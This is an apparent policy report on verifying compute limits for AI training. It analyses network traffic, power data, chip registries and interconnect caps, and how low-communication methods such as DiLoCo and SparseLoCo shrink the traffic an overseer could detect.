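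Traffic is more useful for low thresholds. All four runs in the table exceed 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, although the smallest would barely exceed it if each number took 4 bytes. So if an overseer had shown that the traffic came from a single training run, the traffic would be strong evidence that the run exceeded that limit.

The formula also covers only the training that the sites did together. If the developer trained the model at one site for a month before connecting the other, that month's training would count toward the legal thresholds but produce no traffic on the link.

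### Whether the run breaks a rule

Even an exact figure for compute doesn't show that a developer has done anything illegal. California allows training above 10^26 FLOP, but its law requires developers of such models to publish safety information and report incidents, and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A regulator would look for violations in the developer's documents and conduct rather than on its network. In the EU, the regulator would have to check whether the company had notified the Commission on time, and traffic records could help by showing roughly when a run started.

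A treaty that bans large runs requires fewer additional facts, but still some. Rahman writes that the proposal by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model. This is lower than the limit for pretraining, so a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could be legal with approval if it was pretraining but would be banned if it was fine-tuning. The sites can exchange gradients of the same size at the same rhythm in both cases.

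### Filling the gaps with other evidence

The most useful addition to traffic data is the number of chips at each site. In the table above, the two dense runs look the same on the network, but one needs 16,000 H100s and the other 64,000. With a registry of chip locations, an overseer could tell whether the larger run was possible. Rahman considers registries especially effective against split training, which is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips.

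Power data can serve as a check on the registry. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the two dense runs would draw roughly 22 and 90 megawatts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a data center's energy use into an estimate of the operations it performed, but expect this to catch only large violations. Like a count of chips, the estimate is only an upper limit.

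Power measurements can also help show that the work is training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a single NVIDIA H200 chip 10 million times per second. From five-second recordings, they could tell training from the use of finished models and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Putting such a probe on every chip would be impractical for an overseer, so Kimpson and colleagues studied a single meter for a whole facility. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a 1 percent false alarm rate, as long as it took at least two readings per second and the operator was not hiding anything.

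That result needs testing on real data centers, since the power use was simulated. The method also searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3 seconds, so it would miss the reference run's 20-second steps unless someone extended the range. But it might be particularly useful for split runs. The length of a training step drifts over time, so if two sites are training one model together, the cycles in their power use should drift in the same way at the same time. That would be very hard to explain as a coincidence. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison.

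Cloud companies' records can show who is renting the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how ready each one was. Governments could use the providers' billing and technical records now, while identity checks on customers need some more work. Chips with secure built-in operation counters would measure compute directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them.

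People can answer the questions that measurements leave open. An engineer who worked on the run would probably know the batch size, whether the model was new and what the company had told the regulator. Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying whistleblowers, and point to a US program for reporting financial crimes. In one case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Because a developer may try to keep its staff from contacting anyone, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews.

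Inspectors could read the developer's logs and code, which would settle most of the remaining questions if the records were genuine. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a monitor inside the machines that could distinguish training from serving users by watching for changes in memory. Training constantly changes a model's parameters, while serving users does not. They estimate that such a monitor would take up to three years to develop.

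Wasil and colleagues conclude that no single method is foolproof and that overseers should combine several with different weaknesses. For split runs, overseers could use chip registries and lease records to choose which sites to watch, then use traffic and power data to choose which of those to inspect.

### Finding split workloads in the cloud

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns this kind of combination into a procedure meant to catch compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among cloud accounts or providers to avoid reporting it. The procedure assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that they verify their customers' identities, and that they share records of large workloads with each other or with a regulator.

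The procedure first screens each workload by its total operations, speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. If all three exceed set limits, the workload counts as training. If only one or two do, it counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest a screening limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26, so that the screen also catches the parts of a divided run.

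The procedure then adds up the compute of a customer's suspicious workloads if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data. It calls for an inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or if the workloads' combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years.

Seferis and Fist's procedure uses traffic metadata to decide which parallel workloads to add together. They would set the limit for data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of gradient updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For 100 days of the reference run, the product is about 860,000 TB. A thousandth of that is 860 TB, or an average of 0.8 Gbps. Many legitimate customers send that much between two groups of machines, so the procedure relies on the compute and speed limits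 to exclude most of them.

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can add fake activity to a workload but cannot remove the computing that training requires, so a disguised run would still exceed the limits. This is a good argument that the procedure would miss few runs, but the procedure could still raise false alarms. A customer needs only about 3,500 H100s to finish 10^26 operations in three years, and a popular chatbot service would use more than that. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections that false alarms would cause because so few companies can afford frontier training.

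The procedure has not been tested on real workloads. It groups workloads by customer, so it depends on identity checks that can detect front companies. A developer that trains in its own data centers has no cloud provider to report it. Rahman and Tajdari add that the approach fails if customers can disguise training so well that the provider doesn't recognize it. Their classifier was 98 percent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the most difficult disguised workloads.

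Seferis and Fist acknowledged that the procedure would fail if the parts of a run could train almost without exchanging data. They thought this unlikely to work for frontier models because the experiments they knew of were about a thousand times smaller.

### Is it realistic to monitor distributed computing?

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech who studies internet governance, rejects the idea behind all these proposals. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he describes AI as a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of data, chips, networks and software. He writes that governing AI as such would require "total control of distributed computing", and that governments should instead regulate particular uses of machine learning. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025), he adds that current proposals are often infeasible or would centralize power so much that they could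 backfire on their supporters.

This overstates what an overseer would need today. A regulator could request traffic totals from the dozen or so companies able to supply a frontier run, without controlling anyone else's computing. Mueller's alternative, rules on particular uses, also wouldn't help a government worried about the training itself, because such rules take effect only once the model exists.

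Rahman supports limits on training compute but expects monitoring of internet traffic to be ineffective. The runs Rahman analyzes are much harder to detect than the reference run because they consist of many small groups of chips that communicate over ordinary internet connections. Their traffic would be no larger than a household's. Rahman prefers chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections, but also calls for more research on whether traffic could reveal such runs.

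Mueller's objection becomes stronger as the sites get smaller. An overseer watching 1,000 small sites instead of 140 large ones would have about 500,000 pairs to check, and a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them. To investigate that many, the overseer would need detailed records from ordinary networks, including those of people who have nothing to do with AI.

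## How low-communication training shrinks the traffic

The traffic estimates so far assume that sites exchange their full gradients at every step. Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have developed methods that exchange much less data. They want to use chips that aren't connected by a fast network and to keep a run going when some chips fail, but less communication also leaves less traffic for an overseer to detect. With settings tested on smaller models, the reference run's average traffic would fall from 800 Gbps to 2 Gbps.

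### DiLoCo step by step

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, describe it as a form of federated learning, a family of techniques for training one model on many separate devices. One round works like this:

1. All N replicas start from the same parameters, θ.
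2. Each replica takes H training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Replica i ends up with parameters θ_i.
3. Each replica calculates how far its parameters have moved, Δ_i = θ − θ_i. This is its pseudo-gradient, so called because the next steps treat it like a gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_N) / N.
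5. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, applies Δ to the old parameters θ. All replicas start the next round from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts the round at 1.00. After 100 steps it has reached 0.90 in one replica and 0.80 in the other, so the pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. If the outer optimizer only subtracted this average, both replicas would continue from 0.85, the midpoint. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. According to Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), momentum gave much better models than simple averaging in the original experiments.

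The chips within a replica still exchange gradients at every step, but that traffic stays on the site's local network. Only the pseudo-gradients have to cross the wide-area link. A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, just like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before. Average traffic falls because the sites exchange pseudo-gradients only once every H steps. With H = 100, each site in the reference run sends 2 TB every 2,000 seconds instead of every 20 seconds, which averages 8 Gbps.

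### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo in this form still needs a fast link, because all the data has to cross at once while the chips wait. On a 100 Gbps link, sending the reference run's 2 TB would take 160 seconds, and the chips would be idle about 7 percent of the time.

Streaming DiLoCo, proposed by Douillard and colleagues, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total volume doesn't change. In the experiments, each fragment had three layers, so a 24-layer model had eight fragments, and its largest exchange was an eighth as big as synchronizing the whole model at once.

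The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they merge the averaged fragment into their current parameters a few steps later. By then the average is slightly out of date. Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to 10 steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2 percent, but they recommend no more than 5 steps because longer delays hardly reduce the waiting time further.

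Delayed merging seems to work only when the model is exchanged in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that used delayed merging but exchanged the whole model at once. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

### Sending smaller updates

Replicas can also send each number in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Douillard and colleagues send each value of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which keeps only the value's sign and its size to the nearest power of two. The replicas then add up these rough values in full 32-bit precision. The researchers found no loss of quality in models with up to a billion parameters.

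Four bits may be close to the limit for this simple approach. Decoupled DiLoCo tested it on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised the error by 0.09 percent, 2-bit updates by 32 percent, and 1-bit updates by 83 percent. For the reference run, 4-bit updates reduce each exchange from 2 TB to 0.5 TB and the average traffic from 8 Gbps to 2 Gbps.

Another way to save data is to send only the largest values and treat the rest as zero. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, this damaged the model clearly more than lower precision did. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, avoid most of the damage with a method called SparseLoCo. Each replica records what it hasn't sent and adds most of it to its next pseudo-gradient, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

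SparseLoCo cuts the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Every value it sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. An uncompressed block with 32 bits per value is larger by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

which matches the paper's figure of more than 146-fold compression. Compared with the 2-byte numbers of the reference run, the saving is about 73-fold. These factors apply to a single exchange, and the replicas also exchange updates only once every 30 steps.

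### Sites that do not wait for each other

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all replicas must reach the same step before they can synchronize, so if one site fails, the others soon have to wait for it. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this requirement by letting each site train at its own speed. Each site exchanges fragments with a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared copy of the model.

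When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from the sites that are ready. In most of the team's experiments, one site was enough. The syncer then waits briefly for others, merges their versions of the fragment with more weight on sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. The team used 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment goes out at every step. They also made the fragments nearly equal in size to keep the network load even.

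The main reason for this design is reliability. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, the chips did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when the run could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With Decoupled DiLoCo and eight sites, they did so 88 percent of the time.

The method also allows sites to use different hardware. In one test, four replicas ran on one generation of Google's TPU chips and four on another, and the slowest were at least 18 percent slower than the fastest. When all eight had to wait for each other, they were productive 84 percent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo raised this to 100 percent and produced models of about the same quality. Without the grace period, however, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

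### What would be left of the reference run's traffic

The table applies each method to the reference run's two sites. The figures are calculated because the largest published tests used much smaller models. The last column shows how long each transfer would take over a dedicated 100 Gbps link.

| Method | Each site sends | Average rate | Time per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 TB every 20 seconds | 800 Gbps | Does not fit |
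| DiLoCo, H = 100, 2 bytes per number | 2 TB every 2,000 seconds | 8 Gbps | 160 seconds |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits | 0.5 TB every 2,000 seconds | 2 Gbps | 40 seconds |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 4 bits, 25 fragments | 20 GB every 80 seconds | 2 Gbps | 1.6 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 4 bits, 24 fragments | 21 GB every 20 seconds | 8 Gbps | 1.7 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 27 GB every 600 seconds | 0.4 Gbps | 2.2 seconds |

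Low-communication training cuts the traffic between data centers by a factor of 100 to about 2,000. At 2 Gbps, the reference run sends 22 TB a day instead of 8,600 TB, and many companies back up 22 TB a day.

The peak traffic rate depends on whether the chips wait for the exchange. DiLoCo without fragments or overlap sends its data as fast as the link allows, so its peak rate is no lower than data parallelism's on the same link. If the developer accepts 5 percent idle time, the 4-bit version needs a link of about 38 Gbps. With overlap, a little more than 2 Gbps is enough, and the traffic can be almost constant.

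DiLoCo's traffic cycle can be easier to see than that of ordinary data parallelism. Five-minute counter readings hide the 20-second cycle of ordinary data parallelism, but DiLoCo's 40-second burst every 33 minutes adds about 13 Gbps to one reading in every six or seven. Anyone who plotted the readings from a quiet link would notice it. Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo send fragments so often that five-minute readings don't show this slow cycle.

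Ordinary traffic makes all of this harder to see. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 100 Gbps link carries an average of 50 Gbps for other customers, and its five-minute readings typically vary by 5 Gbps. A single burst of 13 Gbps would stand out only a little. But if the cycle length stayed nearly constant, an analyst could line up the 43 cycles in a day and average them, which would reduce the random variation to less than 1 Gbps and make the burst obvious. A steady 2 Gbps has no repeating pattern and is smaller than the normal variation. If the analyst did notice that the average had risen, a new customer could explain it equally well.

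Flow records would still show the traffic if they covered the link and identified the endpoints. At 4,096 bytes per packet, 0.5 TB is about 122 million packets, and a router that samples 1 in 10,000 would record about 12,000 of them each cycle. An observer could therefore measure the exchange accurately, but would have little reason to single out this pair of sites from the others that exchange 2 Gbps.

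### Tests over long distances

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulates the training of a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centers, with one-second steps. Data parallelism needed 198 Gbps of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 Gbps.

Those numbers are the link capacity each method needs, so their ratio overstates the difference in traffic. By the traffic formula, data parallelism would average about 130 Gbps in this example. The simulation behind the 0.84 Gbps figure for Decoupled DiLoCo seems to use less frequent exchanges than the team's experiments did. With a full exchange every 24 steps, as in the experiments, the formula gives about 1.4 Gbps, more than a 0.84 Gbps link can carry.

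The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, with one replica in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Google puts the bandwidth between the regions at 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as with all eight replicas in one data center, whereas data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 times slower. The team calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth. The run is still good evidence that the method works over real long-distance connections.

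Covenant-72B used much slower connections. Lidin and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing at a time. Each had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection. Anyone could join, and at least 70 different participants did. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier DiLoCo run with a 10-billion-parameter model, trained for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes on each exchange.

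The compression settings imply that each Covenant participant uploaded about 2 GB per round. With 20 contributors, each also downloaded about 37 GB, because it fetched every other participant's update. Averaged over a whole round, this is about 12 megabits per second (Mbps) up and 240 Mbps down. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads. But downloading 37 GB at 500 Mbps takes 10 minutes, so the reported 70 seconds would make sense only if the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips. The exact speeds are therefore uncertain, but the average is very low by the standards of AI networks.

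The traffic also looked different from a gradient exchange between two sites, because participants uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service, Cloudflare R2, and downloaded the others' updates from there. An observer at one participant's connection would have seen far more data coming in than going out, all of it exchanged with Cloudflare. Cloudflare was better placed to see the whole run, and anyone could follow participation on a public blockchain.

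Even across an ocean, bandwidth would be a much bigger obstacle than distance. Suppose two sites 15,000 kilometers apart trained a 30-billion-parameter model over a 25 Gbps connection. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full exchange would take about 19 seconds, which would be very slow if repeated at every step. Light would take only about 0.075 seconds to travel between the sites through fiber.

### What the savings cost

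Model quality tends to fall as the number of replicas grows. Each replica trains on different data, and Decoupled DiLoCo found that the replicas' pseudo-gradients are almost perpendicular. The average of N perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √N, so with 16 replicas, simple averaging would shrink the update to about a quarter of its proper length.

The team corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the average score on image tasks was 37.6 with 8 replicas and 33.6 with 16. Without the correction, 16 replicas scored 28.2. Scores on text tasks hardly changed between 8 and 16 replicas. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce the loss. Douillard and colleagues, who mostly used two replicas, say the most important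 open problem is scaling to more replicas without using more data.

Long gaps between exchanges can also make models worse. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, models trained with H = 30 were as good as those trained with data parallelism. With H = 100, small models were slightly worse, but the difference shrank as the models grew. At 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, the full method with H = 100 and 4-bit updates reached the same error as data parallelism while sending 400 times less data. It scored slightly higher on two of three standard tests and about two points lower on the third.

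DiLoCo also needs more memory. Data parallelism with the usual Adam optimizer stores three numbers for every parameter, the parameter itself and two running averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and the outer optimizer's momentum, which makes five, or about 66 percent more. Streaming DiLoCo needs the additional numbers on the chips only for the fragment it is exchanging and can keep the rest in the servers' cheaper main memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues calculate that this adds about 20 GB to the 1,117 GB already on the chips.

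The extra memory would not deter the developer of the reference run. At 4 bytes per number, the two additional copies need 8 TB, while a site with 30,000 H100s has about 2,400 TB of memory on its chips. Memory matters more for small sites, because each one needs enough for a complete replica.

### From published runs to frontier models

Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs, used about

6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

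Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, which would have needed 20 times its compute to reach the EU's threshold and 200 times to reach California's. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about half that much, which is well above the level at which the treaty would require approval.

The model's quality is hard to judge because Lidin and colleagues didn't train a second model of the same size on the same data with an ordinary method. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against LLaMA-2's 84.3. But LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and learned from different data. The run therefore shows that SparseLoCo can produce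 a competent large model, but not how much the method lowers quality.

Google's experiments compare Decoupled DiLoCo with data parallelism at a smaller scale. With 9 billion parameters and eight replicas, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. With 2 billion parameters, it was slightly worse than data parallelism after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. The team concludes that the method improves relative to data parallelism as runs get larger. This is encouraging for developers, but results from models with up to 9 billion parameters are weak evidence about a model with a trillion.

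Mixture-of-experts models are a further uncertainty. The team tested two, which use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token, and the results were close to those of data parallelism. Frontier models of this kind are far larger, and the sites would have to exchange pseudo-gradients for all the experts.

The bandwidth estimates are easier to extend than the quality results because they depend mostly on arithmetic. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters needed 1 to 5 Gbps with Streaming DiLoCo to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbps respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement stays low because larger models have more data to exchange but also take longer over each step, which leaves more time to send it. The 2 Gbps calculated for the reference run is within the same range.

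A developer with good links may not want to risk low-communication training. NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Ashburn lost little speed to full synchronization, and Gemini 2.5's replicas still trained synchronously. Such developers may find reliability a more persuasive reason to switch. If Decoupled DiLoCo really keeps a million chips productive through constant failures, a developer with plenty of bandwidth could still adopt it, and the traffic would shrink as a side effect.

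### What an outside observer would lose

The best evidence that two sites are working together is that their traffic slows in both directions after a fault. Low-communication training weakens this evidence. With DiLoCo, the unaffected site keeps training until the end of the round, so the only sign of the fault may be that the next exchange is late. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites keep training and exchanging fragments.

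A long outage could still show up in the traffic. When a site returns, Decoupled DiLoCo copies the model and the optimizer's running averages from another site, together three times the size of the model. The copy has to arrive within H steps. In the reference run with H = 24 and 2 bytes per number, that would be 6 TB in 8 minutes, or 100 Gbps in one direction on a link that normally carries 8 Gbps. An observer would probably notice this, but restoring a backup could produce similar traffic.

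Looking for a shared drift in two sites' power cycles would also become less useful, because DiLoCo sites take their steps independently for a whole round, and Decoupled DiLoCo sites can run at permanently different speeds.

An observer could also infer even less about training compute from the traffic. In ordinary data parallelism, each exchange corresponds to one step, but with low-communication training, an observer who sees 0.5 TB every 2,000 seconds doesn't know whether the sites took 30 steps between exchanges or 500. Model size is uncertain too, because 0.5 TB could represent a trillion parameters at 4 bits each or 250 billion at 2 bytes each.

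A developer would need no new fiber and perhaps no leased wavelength, so the slower signals from construction and leasing would disappear. At 2 Gbps, the reference run's average traffic would fit on a 10 Gbps business internet connection. This could help an overseer because a carrier's routers could then keep flow records, but the carrier would have to search for the run among all its other customers' traffic.

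Automatic limits on traffic would need to be much lower to catch these runs. The 4-bit version of DiLoCo would still exceed the 0.8 Gbps limit calculated earlier for Seferis and Fist's procedure, but a run with Covenant-72B's level of compression would not. A lower limit would also apply to many more customers who have nothing to do with training.

Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak against low-communication training. That judgment fits the numbers above for an outsider watching shared links. It applies less to a link whose normal traffic is known and very low, and DiLoCo was detected in one test on a metered link. Low-communication methods don't reduce the number of chips a run needs or the electricity those chips use, so chip registries and power records remain as useful as before for finding large sites.

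## Metering traffic at a data center's boundary by agreement

Someone watching a shared link from outside has to guess which sites belong together and what their normal traffic looks like. Most of this guesswork is unnecessary if the data center's operator agrees to monitoring, perhaps because a treaty requires it. The operator declares every link that leaves the building, and the overseer can measure ordinary traffic for a few weeks before deciding what counts as suspicious. The agreement can also require a device that limits how much data crosses those links, which would slow a forbidden training run even if nobody detected it.

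Consent covers only the chips that the operator declares, so an overseer would still need chip registries and inspections to find any others.

### From fixed sets to interconnect limits

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast connections to each other but are hard to connect to more chips. Manufacturers would have to build this restriction into new hardware. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. In their version, the operator divides its chips into pods, each with a fast internal network, and special networking equipment restricts each pod's connection to everything else. This also restricts traffic between sites, because data has to leave its pod before it can leave the building.

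Such a limit relies on training needing far more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model for users). A pod doing inference only has to receive and send tokens, while pods that train one model together have to exchange gradients. Scher and Thiergart compared the two for Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 H100s in each pod. One gradient is 812 GB and a training step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod would send 131 GB per second. For inference, they assumed 40,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each, or 85 KB per second, so training would need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

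They then allowed for low-communication training. If the pods synchronized 100 times less often and compressed each exchange 100-fold, each would send

812 GB / 100 / (6.2 seconds × 100) ≈ 13 MB per second

A proposed cap of 125 KB per second (1 Mbps) leaves room for the tokens but would slow even this run about 100-fold. Pipeline parallelism wouldn't get around the cap, because a token's activations are much larger than the token. In one example, the cap would allow activations for only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, while Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million.

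The equipment would have a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting, so inspectors or cameras could check it without seeing any code or data. Operators need the fast setting to load models, since loading Llama at 1 Mbps would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing it briefly, for example once every 48 hours. A developer could use these openings to synchronize a training run, but the replicas would take about 28,000 steps between openings, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo experiments they cite. A government that left the treaty could easily reverse the limit by flipping all its switches.

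The limit works best around small groups of chips, because inference traffic grows with the number of chips inside the boundary, while the size of a gradient does not. The researcher Naci Cankaya estimates in the newsletter nacicankaya that a group of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot sends about 0.77 Gbps, because the usual format adds about 250 bytes of labels to every token. At that rate, one site of the reference run, with about 31,500 H100s, would send users about 95 Gbps if it did only inference. A cap on the whole site would have to allow this much traffic, so the reference run's 2 Gbps with 4-bit DiLoCo would fit under the cap. Even if the operator kept the labels out of the traffic crossing the boundary, the tokens alone would come to about 0.8 Gbps.

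### A test with four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version of such a system and tried to get a training run past it. Aaron Scher, co-author of the earlier proposal, supervised the project. The setup had two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gbps Ethernet link. A program on each server exported the network counters to a database, which sampled them every 15 seconds. The system raised an alert when traffic between the servers exceeded 1 MB per second or totaled more than 2 GB in an hour.

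Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers for both Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. Text inference with Llama 2 70B averaged about 10 kB per second, at least 200,000 times less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, using 500 local steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the steady stream became bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second separated by long gaps. Each burst was still more than 100 times the alert level, so the system detected the run.

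Spreading the bursts out would not have avoided the alert. At 2 GB per second, the ordinary run's 10 TB takes about 1.4 hours to send. If the DiLoCo run lasted equally long, its 100 GB would average 20 MB per second, still 20 times the alert level.

Compression is a more serious threat, and the test covered only a basic version of DiLoCo. If the updates used 2 bytes per number, SparseLoCo's 73-fold compression would reduce the 100 GB to about 1.4 GB and the average to 0.27 MB per second, below both alert levels. That average is still 27 times the text traffic, so an overseer could catch such a run by lowering the limit. Nobody seems to have shown that this much compression works with 500 local steps.

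A lower limit would cause problems for other services, however. In nacicankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 KB per second. If all four GPUs in that test shared the work, a pod of 128 chips making images at the same pace per chip could peak at over 20 MB per second, more than the 13 MB per second that Scher and Thiergart calculate for low-communication training of Llama. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore suggest adapting the limit to what each cluster does.

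The equipment could cap traffic at 1 MB per second instead of only raising an alert. The ordinary run would then need almost four months to send its 10 TB. The DiLoCo run would need about 28 hours instead of 1.4, a 20-fold slowdown. That would make a large run very expensive, but it is well below the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin give as an example of a prohibitive one.

### What the test leaves open

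The monitoring program ran on the operator's own servers, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to spoof and suggest it for voluntary use within one country, not between rivals. The program also watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server. It took samples every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts between them until the hourly limit caught them. A physical device that enforces a cap would avoid the sampling problem, but the overseer would still have to make sure no cable bypasses it.

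The models fit on one or two GPUs, whereas companies spread frontier models over dozens of chips or more. Traffic from a real inference cluster could look different, and so could traffic from the many experiments companies run besides their main training runs.

Loading a model also exceeds the limit. Llama 2 70B is about 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest making exceptions for rare bursts, or first sending the model to a server that the overseer trusts, which would check it before passing it on.

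Sarbakysh and Moskvin are least certain about reinforcement learning. A cap does not prevent pods from generating samples, since samples are ordinary inference output, but it does delay the new weights the pods need. At 1 MB per second, the compressed 20 GB update from the earlier example would take 5.6 hours to arrive instead of 10 minutes, so the pods would be working with an old version of the model. They leave open whether that would stop useful training. Scher and Thiergart add that if developers came to spend most of their compute on generating synthetic data, the cap would hardly slow them. The cap also would not stop a developer from training a small model inside one pod, or from fine-tuning only a small fraction of a model's weights, which needs much less traffic.

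### The same traffic on the open internet

Rahman expects internet monitoring to be ineffective against low-communication training, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin detected DiLoCo easily. Both can be right because they compare the training traffic with different background traffic. A Covenant-72B participant downloads about 30 MB per second on average, which would be hard to pick out from other customers' traffic on the open internet. On a link that normally carries 10 kB of text per second, the same download would be 3,000 times the usual traffic.

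Rahman examines whether regulators can safely ignore chips that have only an ordinary internet connection, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin examine what happens when an operator accepts a limit far below that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's result is not evidence that an overseer could find the same run among chips whose owners had not agreed to anything.

### A looser cap with random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 1 Gbps for each pod of 72 GPUs, about 1,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. The higher cap leaves enough room for images. To compensate for it, the proposal sends all requests through a router that assigns each one to a random pod, and it prevents pods from contacting each other directly. Lucid is developing the system, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

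The random router is aimed at pipeline parallelism. Lucid Computing considers a developer who secretly trains a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times what it assumes for today's largest models. Such a model needs 480 TB of memory during training, while a pod has about 30 TB, so the developer would have to divide the layers among at least 16 pods. Activations would have to get from each of these pods to the next, but the router would deliver only about one message in 16 to a pod with the right layers. The proposal calculates

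slowdown = 12,000 × 30 × 8 KB × 16 / 125 MB ≈ 370

The first number is how many tokens a pod could process per second without restrictions. Each token's data crosses between pods 30 times, 15 in each direction, and takes up 8 KB per crossing after fourfold compression. The 16 accounts for misdelivered messages, and the cap allows 125 MB per second.

The company rounds this down to at least 350-fold. An AI research tool produced the analysis. The result follows from the assumptions, but nobody has yet built the system or tried to break it. The routing assumption is especially fragile. If the operator placed only pods with the same layers behind each router, every message would reach a suitable pod, and the slowdown would fall to about 25-fold. Lucid Computing therefore wants auditors to control which pods belong to which router and to reshuffle them regularly.

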